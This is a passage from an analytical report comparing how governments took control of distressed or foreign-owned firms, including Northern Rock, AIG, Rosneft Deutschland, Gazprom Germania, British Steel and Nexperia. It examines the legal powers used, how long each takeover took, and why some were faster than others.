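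At first the Bank of England lent only against Northern Rock's best assets, but by early October these had nearly run out. On 9 October the Bank agreed to lend against everything the company owned, and the Treasury promised to cover any losses. By the end of the year Northern Rock owed about £27 billion, which the Bank could demand at any time and the company could not have repaid.

The British authorities therefore had much the same hold over Northern Rock as the Federal Reserve later had over AIG, but they did not use it to demand most of the shares. The National Audit Office found that the Treasury considered public ownership in September 2007 and judged it the option most likely to reduce the immediate risks to financial stability. But ministers thought a private buyer might come forward, and they feared that nationalisation would unsettle investors in other British banks and damage the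 country's reputation as a financial centre.

Northern Rock began looking for a buyer before the run. Lloyds TSB, a large British bank, was interested if the Bank of England would lend between £20 billion and £30 billion for two years at its official interest rate. The authorities refused because a cheap loan to one bidder would have been unfair to others and counted as state aid under European law. Lloyds TSB withdrew from the talks on 17 September.

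A second sale process drew 14 expressions of interest by 12 October and ten non-binding bids by 16 November. Press reports about the bidding then set off another run, in which customers withdrew more than £1 billion in a week. To calm them, Northern Rock announced on 26 November that it would move ahead with a consortium led by Virgin. This slowed the withdrawals but weakened competition between the bidders, and Virgin's backers soon said they could not commit money before mid-January.

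By mid-December the Treasury had to choose between extending the search and nationalising the bank as soon as possible. A draft bill was ready, but the last day to introduce it before Parliament's Christmas break was 14 December. The Treasury chose to continue the search. On 21 January 2008 it offered to guarantee bonds that would replace the Bank of England's loans, so that a buyer would need less private finance. It also announced that day that it would legislate to nationalise the bank if no acceptable offer emerged.

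The Treasury also became more willing to use its position as the bank's main backer. In September, its lawyers had warned that it must not act as a shadow director. In January, they advised that it could set conditions to protect taxpayers, because any sale now depended on public support. They said such conditions would not count as instructions to the directors, even if the directors had little practical choice but to follow them. AIG's directors were in a similar position eight months later.

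Only Virgin and Northern Rock's own managers made final bids. The Treasury's adviser, the investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimated in its central scenario that the net public subsidy would be £1.3 billion under public ownership, £1.9 billion under the managers' bid and £2.2 billion under Virgin's. In a severe downturn, the managers' bid looked cheaper than public ownership. The public ownership estimate relied on a guess at what Northern Rock would sell for three years later, and Goldman Sachs refused to show the auditors its detailed calculations.

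Timing also favoured nationalisation. A private deal was unlikely to be completed before the end of 2008 and could still have collapsed, but the European Commission required a restructuring or liquidation plan by 17 March. On Sunday 17 February, Darling announced that the government would nationalise Northern Rock.

### Why Britain needed a new law

When the run on Northern Rock began, Britain had no law allowing the government to take over a failing bank, and no draft of one. The Treasury could either keep supporting the bank or let it enter administration, the ordinary British procedure for insolvent companies. An administrator would have worked for all creditors, with no special rules for bank depositors. Customers would have lost access to their savings for months, and the Treasury estimated that taxpayers would have lost between £2 billion and £10 billion.

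Closing the bank in an orderly way was also impractical. Northern Rock closed accounts by hand and estimated that repaying its depositors could take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in up to a quarter of cases.

Officials had known about the gap in the law for years. In 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the regulator tested how they would handle a large financial firm in trouble, and found their thinking on insolvent firms undeveloped. In 2005 they concluded that existing law would not be enough in a crisis. But the economy was doing well, and the Treasury gave other work priority. It began preparing a consultation paper only in 2007 and published it that October, after the run. Edward Leigh, who chaired the parliamentary committee that reviewed the case, said the Treasury "must never again be so ill-prepared", according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern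 Rock* (2009).

The lack of a law allowing ministers to nationalise Northern Rock explains only part of the five-month delay. The Treasury saw this as a serious practical barrier to acting quickly, but ministers also wanted a private sale and decided against introducing a bill in December. Even if they had had the power in September, they might still have spent months looking for a buyer. The law would have mattered more if another run had forced them to nationalise the bank overnight.

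Once ministers decided, Parliament passed the bill in three days. The House of Commons introduced it and completed its debates on 19 February. The House of Lords received it the next day, and on 21 February the two houses settled their differences over amendments and the bill became law, according to the timetable in HM Treasury's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008). Parliament could act this quickly partly because the Treasury had set up a team five months earlier to draft legislation in case it needed to take over the bank.

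### What the Act let the Treasury do

The UK's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* let the Treasury transfer a bank's shares by issuing an order. The Treasury could do this to maintain financial stability if it believed stability would otherwise be seriously threatened, or to protect the public interest if it had already given the bank financial support to maintain stability. As with the Chinese statutes, the officials who would use the power also decided whether the conditions were met, and they did not need a court's approval first.

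The Act covered banks and building societies incorporated in Britain and did not mention Northern Rock. Darling told the Commons that the government had "no intention at present" of using it on any other institution, according to UK Parliament's summary of the bill. Seven months later the Treasury used it on another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley. The power to start a new takeover lasted only a year, until permanent legislation replaced it.

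A transfer order could take effect before Parliament had debated it, though either house could later vote to annul it. The Treasury had to make a compensation order within three months, and both houses had to approve it first. The Act required the valuer to assume that all public support had ended, which eventually reduced the value of Northern Rock's shares to zero.

The Treasury could also suspend other laws that obstructed a takeover. It could backdate an order to the day it announced its intention and cancel the effects of transactions made since then. This reduced the risk that owners or creditors would use the time after a public announcement to frustrate the takeover.

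The Treasury signed its order for Northern Rock on 21 February, the day the Act became law. It relied on the second purpose, protecting the public interest after providing support, and did not claim that the order was needed to prevent a new threat to the financial system. HM Treasury's *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* (2008) had these main effects from the start of 22 February:

- All the shares passed to the Treasury Solicitor, a government lawyer who held them for the Treasury. No shareholder had to sign anything.
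- The Treasury Solicitor had all the rights of the sole shareholder at once, even before the company's register showed the change.
- The Treasury could appoint or dismiss directors by written notice.
- The shares left the stock exchange, and employees and others lost any rights they had to receive shares.
- Under many of the company's contracts, the other parties could not treat the takeover as a default or use it to demand early repayment.
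- Ministers, Treasury officials and the Bank of England could no longer count as shadow directors under a list of company laws.

The Treasury installed Ron Sandler as executive chairman, and by 26 February Northern Rock had removed some directors and appointed new ones. The share register rule avoided the uncertainty over who was in charge that later arose at Anbang.

### How long the two cases took

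| | AIG | Northern Rock |
|---|---|---|
| First documented sign of crisis | About September 2007, when early warning signs appeared | 13 August 2007, when the bank alerted its regulator |
| Decision to take control | 16 September 2008 | 17 February 2008 |
| Control in practice | 16 September 2008, when the board accepted the terms | 22 February 2008, when the shares passed to the Treasury |
| Warning period | About 12 months | About 6 months (188 days) |
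| Time to control | Hours | 5 days |

AIG's warning period shrinks to four days if counted from the company's call for help on 12 September, and Northern Rock's to about five months if counted from the emergency loan. Both governments spent much of the warning period hoping for a private solution, as Chinese officials did with Baoshang.

How long the government took to gain control of AIG depends on how control is defined. The trial court found that no binding agreement entitled the government to equity until 22 September, which would mean it took six days. A stricter test would require the government's trust to hold voting shares, which it did only in 2009. The earliest date fits best because AIG depended on the New York Fed for cash from the first night and had already accepted a change of chief executive. But this control was looser than the Treasury's control of Northern Rock, since AIG's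 directors stayed in place and still had to approve the final agreement.

The British figure of five days is more reliable, because final bids arrived over the weekend of 16 and 17 February and ministers could not have made their final choice much before they announced it. But it leaves out the months officials spent drafting the bill. If they had started only on 17 February, the takeover would probably have taken weeks.

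### Consent under pressure and a new statute

Because AIG consented, the American government did not have to pass a law during the worst week of the crisis. But an offer like this works only if the company badly needs something from the government that no one else can provide. A company with enough cash for a few more months could have refused or bargained, and the Federal Reserve's existing legal powers would have been of little use.

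Britain might have struck a similar bargain with Northern Rock, which was just as dependent on public money, but the bank's shareholders would have been an obstacle. At a meeting on 15 January 2008, the hedge fund SRM proposed that the directors should need shareholders' approval to issue shares or to buy or sell assets. Most shareholders supported the proposal, but it fell short of the required three-quarters majority. If it had passed, shareholders could have blocked a rescue that depended on new shares, whereas they had no vote on the transfer order.

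Because the US government took control of AIG through a deal with the company, it could get only what the company was able to hand over. AIG's board could promise new shares but could not take away existing ones, and the government had to wait until 2011 to convert its stake. The British order nationalising Northern Rock transferred every share at once and changed the rights of lenders and other outsiders without their consent. Ministers needed a majority in Parliament to get that power, and they had to announce their plans in public. They set out the likely terms of nationalisation four weeks before the final decision, but the hedge funds SRM and RAB Capital still bought more shares in February.

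## How does a German trusteeship take control away from an owner?

In 2022 the German government used trusteeships to take control of Gazprom Germania and Rosneft Deutschland without their Russian owners' consent and, at first, without acquiring any shares. It placed Gazprom Germania under trusteeship four days after Gazprom tried to give up the subsidiary, and Rosneft Deutschland almost six months after that company's managers had asked the government for help.

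### What a trusteeship order does

The economics ministry creates a trusteeship by publishing an order in the Federal Gazette, the government's official journal, without needing a court's approval first. The order for Rosneft Deutschland also covered its sister company, RN Refining & Marketing. According to Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*, a 2023 judgment of Germany's highest administrative court, the order gave the Bundesnetzagentur the owners' votes until 15 March 2023, with the same powers over managers and assets as at Gazprom Germania. The two companies had to pay for the trusteeship.

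Votes give especially strong control over these two companies because both are GmbHs, German private limited companies. A GmbH's shareholders can give its managing directors binding instructions, so an agency that holds all the votes can run the business from day to day. The agency can also veto asset disposals, which prevents a director still loyal to the old owner from signing away assets before the agency finds a replacement.

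The trustee cannot sell the owner's stake, though the owner still can. Under the Energy Security Act, the trustee must also try to keep the company running in line with its importance to the energy supply. At first, the trustee could transfer company property only when necessary to preserve the firm's value. Parliament loosened that limit in June 2023 with the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes und des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), which lets the trustee order further transfers under certain conditions.

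Controlling the managers was of little use if banks and suppliers still refused to deal with a Russian-owned firm. The agency therefore issued a letter of comfort, a written assurance for business partners. Its latest version, Bundesnetzagentur's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026), addresses banks, service providers and customers.

### Gazprom Germania, March to November 2022

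On 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom handed Gazprom Germania over to Russian buyers who wanted to liquidate it. On 4 April the ministry placed the company under trusteeship.

The ministry relied on section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which covers dealings between Germany and other countries. The law firm Oppenhoff's *Operation of critical infrastructures and public security* (2022) explains that the law gave the ministry such powers only in certain situations connected with an acquisition. Gazprom's attempt to give up the subsidiary had created such a situation. If Gazprom had kept its shares and let the subsidiary run out of money, the ministry would probably have needed another legal basis.

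Even with an acquisition, the legal basis was open to challenge. Three days after the order, *Eine “treue Hand” für schwere Zeiten* (2022), on the law blog Verfassungsblog, called the step politically and economically convincing but legally shaky. It objected that the Act provided for a trusteeship through an ordinance, which is a general legal rule, while the ministry had issued an administrative order against one company. A trusteeship law that Parliament passed in 2026 avoids the problem by stating that the ministry acts through an administrative order.

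The trusteeship stopped the liquidation but could not secure Gazprom Germania's gas. In May 2022, Russia imposed sanctions on the company and many of its subsidiaries, which cut them off from Russian supplies. The government kept the business going with loans from the state-owned bank KfW, and in June the company was renamed SEFE (Securing Energy for Europe). On 14 November, 224 days after taking control, the federal government nationalised the company, becoming its sole owner through a recapitalisation that eliminated the old owner's stake.

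### The new power in the Energy Security Act

Rosneft was not trying to transfer its German companies to anyone, so the ministry could not use the same power against them. The Energy Security Act did not clearly authorize action against them either. It dated from the 1970s oil crisis and let the government restrict energy use, cap prices and ban driving. Faber and Schröder write in *Neue Instrumente für die Versorgungssicherheit* that before 2022 the act had no explicit provision for measures against individual companies.

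The Bundestag, the lower house of Parliament, passed an amendment to the Act on 12 May 2022, 38 days after the Gazprom Germania order. The amendment added section 17 on trusteeships and section 18 on expropriation. Parliament amended the Act again in July, and that version applied when the ministry acted against Rosneft.

The wording in *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung*, the Energy Security Act, sets three conditions for a trusteeship:

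1. The company, or one affiliated with it, operates critical infrastructure in the energy sector.
2. There is a concrete danger that, without a trusteeship, the company will not perform its part in supplying the country with energy.
3. The security of the energy supply is under threat.

Regulations define critical infrastructure by size. A refinery qualifies if it makes at least 420,000 tonnes of fuel a year. The PCK refinery in Schwedt made about 10.3 million tonnes of oil products in 2021. Rosneft Deutschland held only 37.5% of PCK's shares, but it counted as an operator because it ran the refinery jointly with the other shareholders.

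Oppenhoff notes that the Act gives no further criteria for a concrete danger, so the ministry has broad discretion. The test is still narrower than the test for measures under foreign trade law, where likely harm to public interests can be enough. As under the Chinese takeover statutes, the officials who would use the power decide first whether the conditions are met, and they can act before the company fails.

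A trusteeship under section 17 can last up to six months, and the ministry can renew it for up to six months at a time if the conditions still apply. The Act does not limit the number of renewals. A Chinese takeover can run longer before it needs an extension, but must end after two years.

### Rosneft Deutschland, February to September 2022

Rosneft Deutschland's managers wrote to the ministry on 23 March 2022, four weeks after the invasion. Important business partners, including the company's main bank, had stopped working with it or announced that they would, even where sanctions did not require this. The managers warned that the company could become insolvent unless the ministry helped reassure these partners.

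The ministry responded with its own letter of comfort. It explained that European Union sanctions did not cover the German subsidiaries of sanctioned Russian companies, and stressed how important these firms were to Germany's supply. The managers later asked for a second letter but did not get one. Officials had begun to consider other options, including a trusteeship, at the end of March.

They discussed these options with company representatives on 26 July, and Rosneft Deutschland's managers warned that Russia was likely to retaliate against a trusteeship. In mid-August, people inside the companies confidentially told the ministry that the owners were trying to withdraw large sums by demanding payment for oil far in advance. Employees had also received three months' salary at once and had heard that they would get no more during that time.

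On 19 August the Russian parent emailed Rosneft Deutschland to ask for earlier payment for crude oil. Under the existing contract, payment was due by the middle of the month after delivery. The parent now wanted payment for a whole month's oil by the middle of that same month, before the second half had been delivered. The email linked this request to keeping deliveries uninterrupted, which the Bundesverwaltungsgericht read as a threat to interrupt them.

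By 29 August the ministry had reports that the parent expected up to six months' payment in advance. Rosneft Deutschland bought about €300 million of oil a month, so six months' worth would have come to about €1.8 billion, all the cash it had.

German law normally requires the authorities to hear an owner before they interfere with its rights. The ministry skipped this step because it feared the owners would use even a short notice period to empty the companies' accounts. Officials recorded their reasons in a memo of 1 September and included them in a decision paper of 12 September. The ministry dated the order 14 September and published it on 16 September. It had held discussions with the managers without revealing that it was about to act.

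Despite these concerns, the ministry did not act especially quickly, publishing the order 32 days after the first tips about the cash. The economics minister, Robert Habeck, said the step had taken time and careful preparation, according to the Bundesregierung's *Federal Government places Rosneft Deutschland under trust management*. The government announced an aid package for the refinery's region on the same day, including €400 million to upgrade an oil pipeline from the port of Rostock.

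The ministry also argued for a trusteeship because PCK was designed for Russian crude from the Druzhba pipeline, and it did not believe the refinery could switch to other suppliers while Rosneft was in charge. Rosneft's side replied that its companies had not refused to switch and had trouble with business partners only in isolated cases. It challenged the order in court but lost in March 2023.

### Why the trusteeship lasted

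The ministry renewed the Rosneft trusteeship six times between March 2023 and September 2025, according to the running record on Rosneft Deutschland's website (2022). The last renewal was due to expire on 10 March 2026.

Section 18 allowed expropriation, which would have ended these renewals. But the German government preferred Rosneft to sell voluntarily, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. The government feared that Russia would retaliate against German companies still operating there, or stop the Kazakh oil that reached PCK through Russia. Expropriation could also have required billions of euros in compensation. However, OSW warned that Rosneft might only be pretending to look for a buyer to gain time.

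In 2025, EU sanctions gave the government a new reason to change the arrangement. The EU had banned dealings with certain Russian state-controlled companies. On 18 July, it exempted companies that a member state had placed under trusteeship, a witness told a parliamentary committee (Deutscher Bundestag, *Protokoll der 20. Sitzung*, 2025). If Rosneft Deutschland's trusteeship had lapsed, most business with it would have become illegal, according to the news site osna.fm (*Germany Places Rosneft Subsidiaries Under Trust Administration to Safeguard Energy Supply*, 2026).

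The governing parties added a new trusteeship power to a bill mainly about criminal penalties for breaking sanctions. The committee discussed the proposal on 17 December 2025, and the Bundestag passed the bill on 15 January 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). The *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), published on 5 February, added section 6a to the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the law the ministry had first used against Gazprom Germania. The ministry issued a new order for the Rosneft companies on 27 February and published it the next day, ten days before the old trusteeship would have expired.

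| | Energy Security Act, section 17 | Foreign Trade and Payments Act, section 6a |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Operators of critical energy infrastructure and their affiliates | German companies under the EU's ban on dealings, if they or their affiliates work in certain sensitive sectors |
| Danger required | The company may not do its part in supplying energy, which threatens the security of supply | A concrete danger to certain public interests, for example that Germany's essential needs go unmet |
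| Hearing the owner first | Normally required, but the ministry can skip it in urgent cases | The ministry can skip it if it would take disproportionate effort or defeat the purpose |
| Duration | Up to six months, with renewals of up to six months each | No fixed limit, but the ministry reviews the conditions every six months |
| If the ministry does nothing | The trusteeship expires | The trusteeship continues |
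| First court to hear a challenge | The Federal Administrative Court, whose decision is final | A higher administrative court |

The trustee has nearly the same powers under both laws, and neither allows it to sell the owner's shares. The biggest change is that section 6a has no renewal deadline, whereas under section 17 the ministry had to justify a new order every six months or lose control. Under section 6a, the ministry must still lift the trusteeship once the conditions no longer apply, and the trusteeship ends automatically if the EU repeals the ban.

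The 2026 law also created an alternative to government control. A company whose owner cannot vote because of the EU ban can ask a local court to appoint an independent custodian, who uses the owner's rights and takes no instructions from the ministry. The ministry can still order a trusteeship while such a request is pending.

### Rosneft's new lawsuit

The Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg received Rosneft's challenge to the new order on 30 March 2026, according to osna.fm's *Rosneft Sues German Government Over Control of PCK Refinery*. Rosneft filed it without full legal arguments, apparently to protect its right to sue. Michael Kellner, a Green member of the Bundestag, said the government had taken a high legal risk and that expropriation would have been safer.

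The open-ended term could help Rosneft's case. In the parliamentary question *Rettung der Raffinerie PCK in Schwedt*, Görke, Wissler and colleagues (2026) reminded the government that the court had warned in its 2023 judgment that a very long trusteeship could have the same effect as an expropriation. They also asked whether the government was considering buying or expropriating the companies.

Meanwhile, the PCK refinery lost an important source of oil on 1 May, when Russia stopped Kazakh deliveries through the Druzhba pipeline, officially because of repairs. The German trustee controlled Rosneft's stake in the refinery, but not the pipeline in Russia. The planned upgrade of the Rostock pipeline was also stuck because the European Commission had not approved it.

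That month the government and Rosneft were negotiating a pause in the lawsuit, according to osna.fm's *Germany Negotiates Potential Pause with Rosneft Over Dispute Blocking German Refinery Operations*. *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026) cites a government answer confirming that the case was on hold by late October. A lawsuit under section 6a does not suspend the order it challenges, so the agency remains in control while the case is paused.

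### How long the two cases took

| | Gazprom Germania | Rosneft Deutschland |
|---|---|---|
| First documented sign of crisis | 31 March 2022, when Gazprom gave up its ownership on paper | 23 March 2022, when the managers asked the ministry for help |
| Decision to take control | 4 April 2022, when the ministry announced the trusteeship | 14 September 2022, the date on the order |
| Control in practice | 4 April 2022 | 16 September 2022, when the ministry published the order and the agency appointed a new chief executive |
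| Warning period | 4 days | About 6 months (175 days) |
| Time to control | Less than a day, from the announcement | 2 days |

If the warning period starts with the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, it lengthens to 39 days for Gazprom Germania and 202 for Rosneft Deutschland. The 39-day figure may better reflect how long officials had to prepare. Rumours that the government might nationalise Russian energy companies had circulated for several days before it acted.

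The Rosneft dates are unusually reliable because the judges examined the ministry's internal file and heard witnesses. But the ministry may have decided before the date on the order. If it had decided by 1 September, when officials explained in writing why they would not hear the owners first, the time to control was 15 days.

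## Why were some takeovers faster than others?

The seven main cases differ much more in how long governments took to decide than in how long they needed to gain control afterwards.

| Company | Warning period | Time to control | Settlement period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang | About 8 months | Less than a day | At least 2 years |
| Baoshang Bank | About 24 months | Less than a day | At least 2 years |
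| Nine Tomorrow Group firms | About 42 months | Less than a day | More than 5 years for at least one firm |
| AIG | About 12 months | Hours | More than 8 years |
| Northern Rock | About 6 months | 5 days | More than 4 years |
| Gazprom Germania | 4 days | Less than a day | At least 7 months |
| Rosneft Deutschland | About 6 months | 2 days | More than 4 years, and still open |

Most of the settlement periods are minimums, because some liquidations and lawsuits continued after the last date on record. For the Chinese takeovers, time to control is measured from the public announcement.

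Four things might explain why some takeovers were faster: the government already had the legal power to act, the owner agreed or was absent, officials were already inside the firm, or something like a bank run created a hard deadline. Six more cases help to test these explanations.

### A power already on the statute book

Britain took over two failing mortgage banks in 2008, first Northern Rock and then Bradford & Bingley, but it had a suitable law from the start only for the second. Bradford & Bingley had been in visible trouble since May, when it asked shareholders for new capital. On Saturday 27 September the Financial Services Authority decided that the bank no longer met the conditions for taking deposits. By Monday morning the Treasury had taken the bank's shares under the Act that Parliament had passed for Northern Rock. It also moved the branches and about £20 billion of savings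 to Abbey, a British bank owned by Spain's Santander.

That took about two days, compared with five for Northern Rock, which followed months of drafting. The new Act was one difference, but officials could also use the Northern Rock order as a model, and the failure of Lehman Brothers 12 days earlier had made waiting look more dangerous.

American regulators moved faster still against Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day. On the morning of 10 March, California's regulator closed the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, as receiver. Under existing US bank law, a receiver immediately acquires the powers of the shareholders, directors and managers.

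In 2008, the US federal government did not have the legal power to take control of AIG as it could a deposit-taking bank, because AIG was an insurance group. American law let the government take control of an ordinary bank as quickly as the Chinese takeover statutes did.

The British Steel case is the best evidence that a government can also act quickly without a suitable law. The company belonged to Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker, and operated Britain's last working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in northern England. In July 2024, Jingye told the business department that its finances were "unsustainable" and that it would have to close the furnaces. In March 2025, it rejected an offer of £500 million. At that point the department had no legal power to intervene, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026).

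Talks about buying raw materials for the furnaces failed on 10 April. Two days later, on a Saturday, Parliament returned from its Easter break and passed an emergency Act the same day. Jingye complained that this had taken "just six hours", in a statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP. The Act let the business secretary give British Steel instructions. Officials and their advisers reached Scunthorpe that evening, and the government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. British Steel announced an interim chief executive on 14 April. Jingye kept its shares, as the Russian owners did under the German trusteeships.

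The lack of an existing law therefore delayed the takeover by two days at most, if ministers decided to take control when the talks failed. Officials had already examined emergency legislation as an option in October 2024. A government without a majority in parliament, or with a determined opposition, could not count on passing a law in a day. It could act first and look for legal authority later, as President Truman did with the American steel mills in 1952, but the Supreme Court ended that seizure within two months.

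A suitable statute can shorten the time to control, but these cases give little reason to think that it shortens the warning period. Chinese regulators had such a statute throughout the two years before they took over Baoshang.

### The owner's consent or absence

AIG's board agreed to the government's terms, the Chinese authorities had detained the controlling owners of Anbang and the Tomorrow Group, and Gazprom had tried to abandon its German subsidiary. In each case, nobody with authority over the company was in a position to resist the takeover.

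Consent can also take the place of a statute in China. The takeover laws cover only certain financial firms, a limit that would also matter for AI developers. Local governments have sent working groups into other companies without using those laws.

HNA, an airline and property conglomerate based in Hainan province, had struggled with its debts since 2017. On 29 February 2020 it announced that the provincial government had set up a working group at HNA's request. The group's leader, Gu Gang, joined HNA's board, while the co-founder Chen Feng stayed on as chairman. A court began restructuring the company a year later. Police detained Chen only in September 2021, so the state gained influence over HNA without first removing its chairman.

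Evergrande, a property developer with about $300 billion in liabilities, warned on 3 December 2021 that it might not be able to honour a $260 million guarantee. That evening the government of Guangdong province summoned its founder, Hui Ka Yan, and said it would send in a working group, again at the company's request. Three days later, Evergrande announced a committee to manage its risks. Managers from state-owned companies sat on it, but Hui chaired it. He remained free until September 2023. A Hong Kong court ordered the company's liquidation in January 2024.

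These two working groups are hard to place on the table's scale. They arrived quickly after the companies asked for help, but the founders kept their posts and, unlike at Anbang, the state did not publicly assume the shareholders' powers. If the groups had to persuade managers rather than replace them, the state had influence but perhaps not control.

An owner's resistance does not necessarily delay the state in gaining control. Rosneft and Jingye both opposed the takeovers of their companies, but the governments still gained control within two days. Resistance can have an effect afterwards, as in the dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen.

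Nexperia belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese technology company. Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, citing "serious governance shortcomings" (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The Act dates from 1952, and no minister had used it before. Karremans's order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

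Karremans accused Zhang of moving production equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. In a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he insisted that the order was not a takeover. The order let the state block harmful decisions but did not put officials in charge of the company.

A court changed Nexperia's management. On 1 October several of the company's executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate the firm. The Dutch state supported their request. Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reports a closed hearing and a ruling on the same day. In October the court suspended Zhang, added a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator.

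The minister's order needed this help because it worked through the head office's authority over its subsidiaries, and so relied on the board to cooperate. Karremans told parliament that the court's measures had made cooperation more likely (Oualhadj and Karremans (2025), in *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*). He denied knowing in advance that the order would need a court's support.

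Neither the minister nor the court could secure Nexperia's operations in China, where the company cut and packaged many of the chips it made in Europe. On 4 October the Chinese government restricted exports from those sites, and some customers had to stop production for lack of chips. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after China began to approve exports again. The Dutch government (2025) called the suspension "a constructive step". Nexperia still had to tell the minister about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites, and he kept the option of reinstating the order.

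The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's measures stayed in force. On 11 February 2026 the judges ordered a full investigation into possible mismanagement, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* (2026). The shares still belong to a Wingtech subsidiary, which has temporarily lost its voting majority. The court said in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that the minister's order played no part in the decision.

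By then, Nexperia had split in two. It lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in late 2025 and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). In May 2026, Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported that the court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company.

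On 11 November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its Chinese claims. Wingtech said the fines could reach €300 million. The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

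The Dutch authorities needed about a day to put someone else in charge of the head office, but more than a year later they still did not control the whole company. An owner's resistance seems to have less effect on how quickly a government can act than on how much control it gets and how long the settlement takes.

### Officials already inside the firm

The officials already working inside Anbang and the Tomorrow Group's firms probably made those handovers smoother, but they were not essential for speed. The American and German governments gained control of AIG and Rosneft Deutschland almost as quickly without having officials inside the companies beforehand.

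In several Western cases, the company's own managers supplied the information that inspectors might otherwise have gathered. Insiders at Rosneft Deutschland provided information, and Nexperia's executives took their complaints to court. The British business department asked British Steel's management for regular updates on raw materials, and learned from them on 31 March 2025 that orders were being cancelled or diverted.

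Early access matters more once the state has to run the business. At Scunthorpe, the new team took over a site short of supplies, and by 25 April it had only one day's worth of iron ore pellets above the minimum stock level. The National Audit Office found that production missed its target almost every week, partly because of old equipment and poor maintenance. A team that had spent months on the site might have known about these problems sooner, though it could not have repaired years of neglect.

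Having officials inside a company may even lengthen the warning period. If supervisors can already stop the company from selling new products or moving its money, waiting seems less risky. This would fit the long delays at Anbang and the Tomorrow Group. But regulators could also have sent in officials because they were not ready to decide.

### A hard deadline

News of a raw material shortage changed ministers' minds about intervening at British Steel. On 28 March 2025 officials advised them to let the furnaces close, because there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe". The government took control 15 days later, on 12 April. If supplies ran out, the furnaces would cool, and restarting them would be costly and complicated. The owner had not become more cooperative in that time, and the department gained its legal power only on the day the government took control.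 Public pressure over jobs may also have grown, but the department's own account stresses the shortage.

The government was much slower when it had no such deadline. On 14 May 2026, it introduced a bill to nationalise British Steel, according to Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill 2026-27*. The bill became law 62 days later, on 15 July, according to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things*. The government took ownership on 16 July, 15 months after it had taken control. Three days later, Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reported that Jingye had begun consultations under an investment treaty. Jingye was still demanding compensation in late August, according to Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international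 investment* (2026).

Deadlines also help explain when governments acted at AIG, which was about to run out of cash, and at Gazprom Germania, which faced liquidation. Supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank long before the run, but they closed it only when it could not have survived another day of withdrawals.

The UK government could wait five months after the run on Northern Rock to nationalise it, because public guarantees and loans had removed the deadline the run created. At Baoshang, a debt sale fell short on 23 May 2019. This may have set the date of the takeover, which came the next day, although regulators had probably started preparing earlier. The nine Tomorrow Group firms faced no public run and had the longest warning period of all.

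Of the four explanations, a deadline best fits the differences in warning periods. It fits the Rosneft Deutschland case less well, since the German ministry waited a month despite fearing that the owners would empty the accounts.

### Does the type of government matter?

Most of China's apparent lead in speed disappears when similar cases are compared. Chinese, British and American regulators took control of Baoshang, Bradford & Bingley and Silicon Valley Bank, respectively, in two days or less, each under a law that covered failing banks. When no law fitted, Chinese officials relied on requests from HNA and Evergrande, much as the American government relied on AIG's consent.

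Democratic governments also kept their plans secret when they thought an owner might react. Karremans told only a small group of ministers about the Nexperia order in advance, because a leak could have set off the transfers he wanted to prevent. Britain transferred British Steel's ownership outside working hours and laid the regulations before Parliament afterwards. A minister apologised to the House of Commons the same day, according to *British Steel* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of debates. Karremans had to give the Dutch parliament a public timeline of his decisions within about two months. Chinese regulators published nothing comparable about Anbang or Baoshang. The British and Dutch governments had to account for their actions, but this did not stop them from acting quickly.

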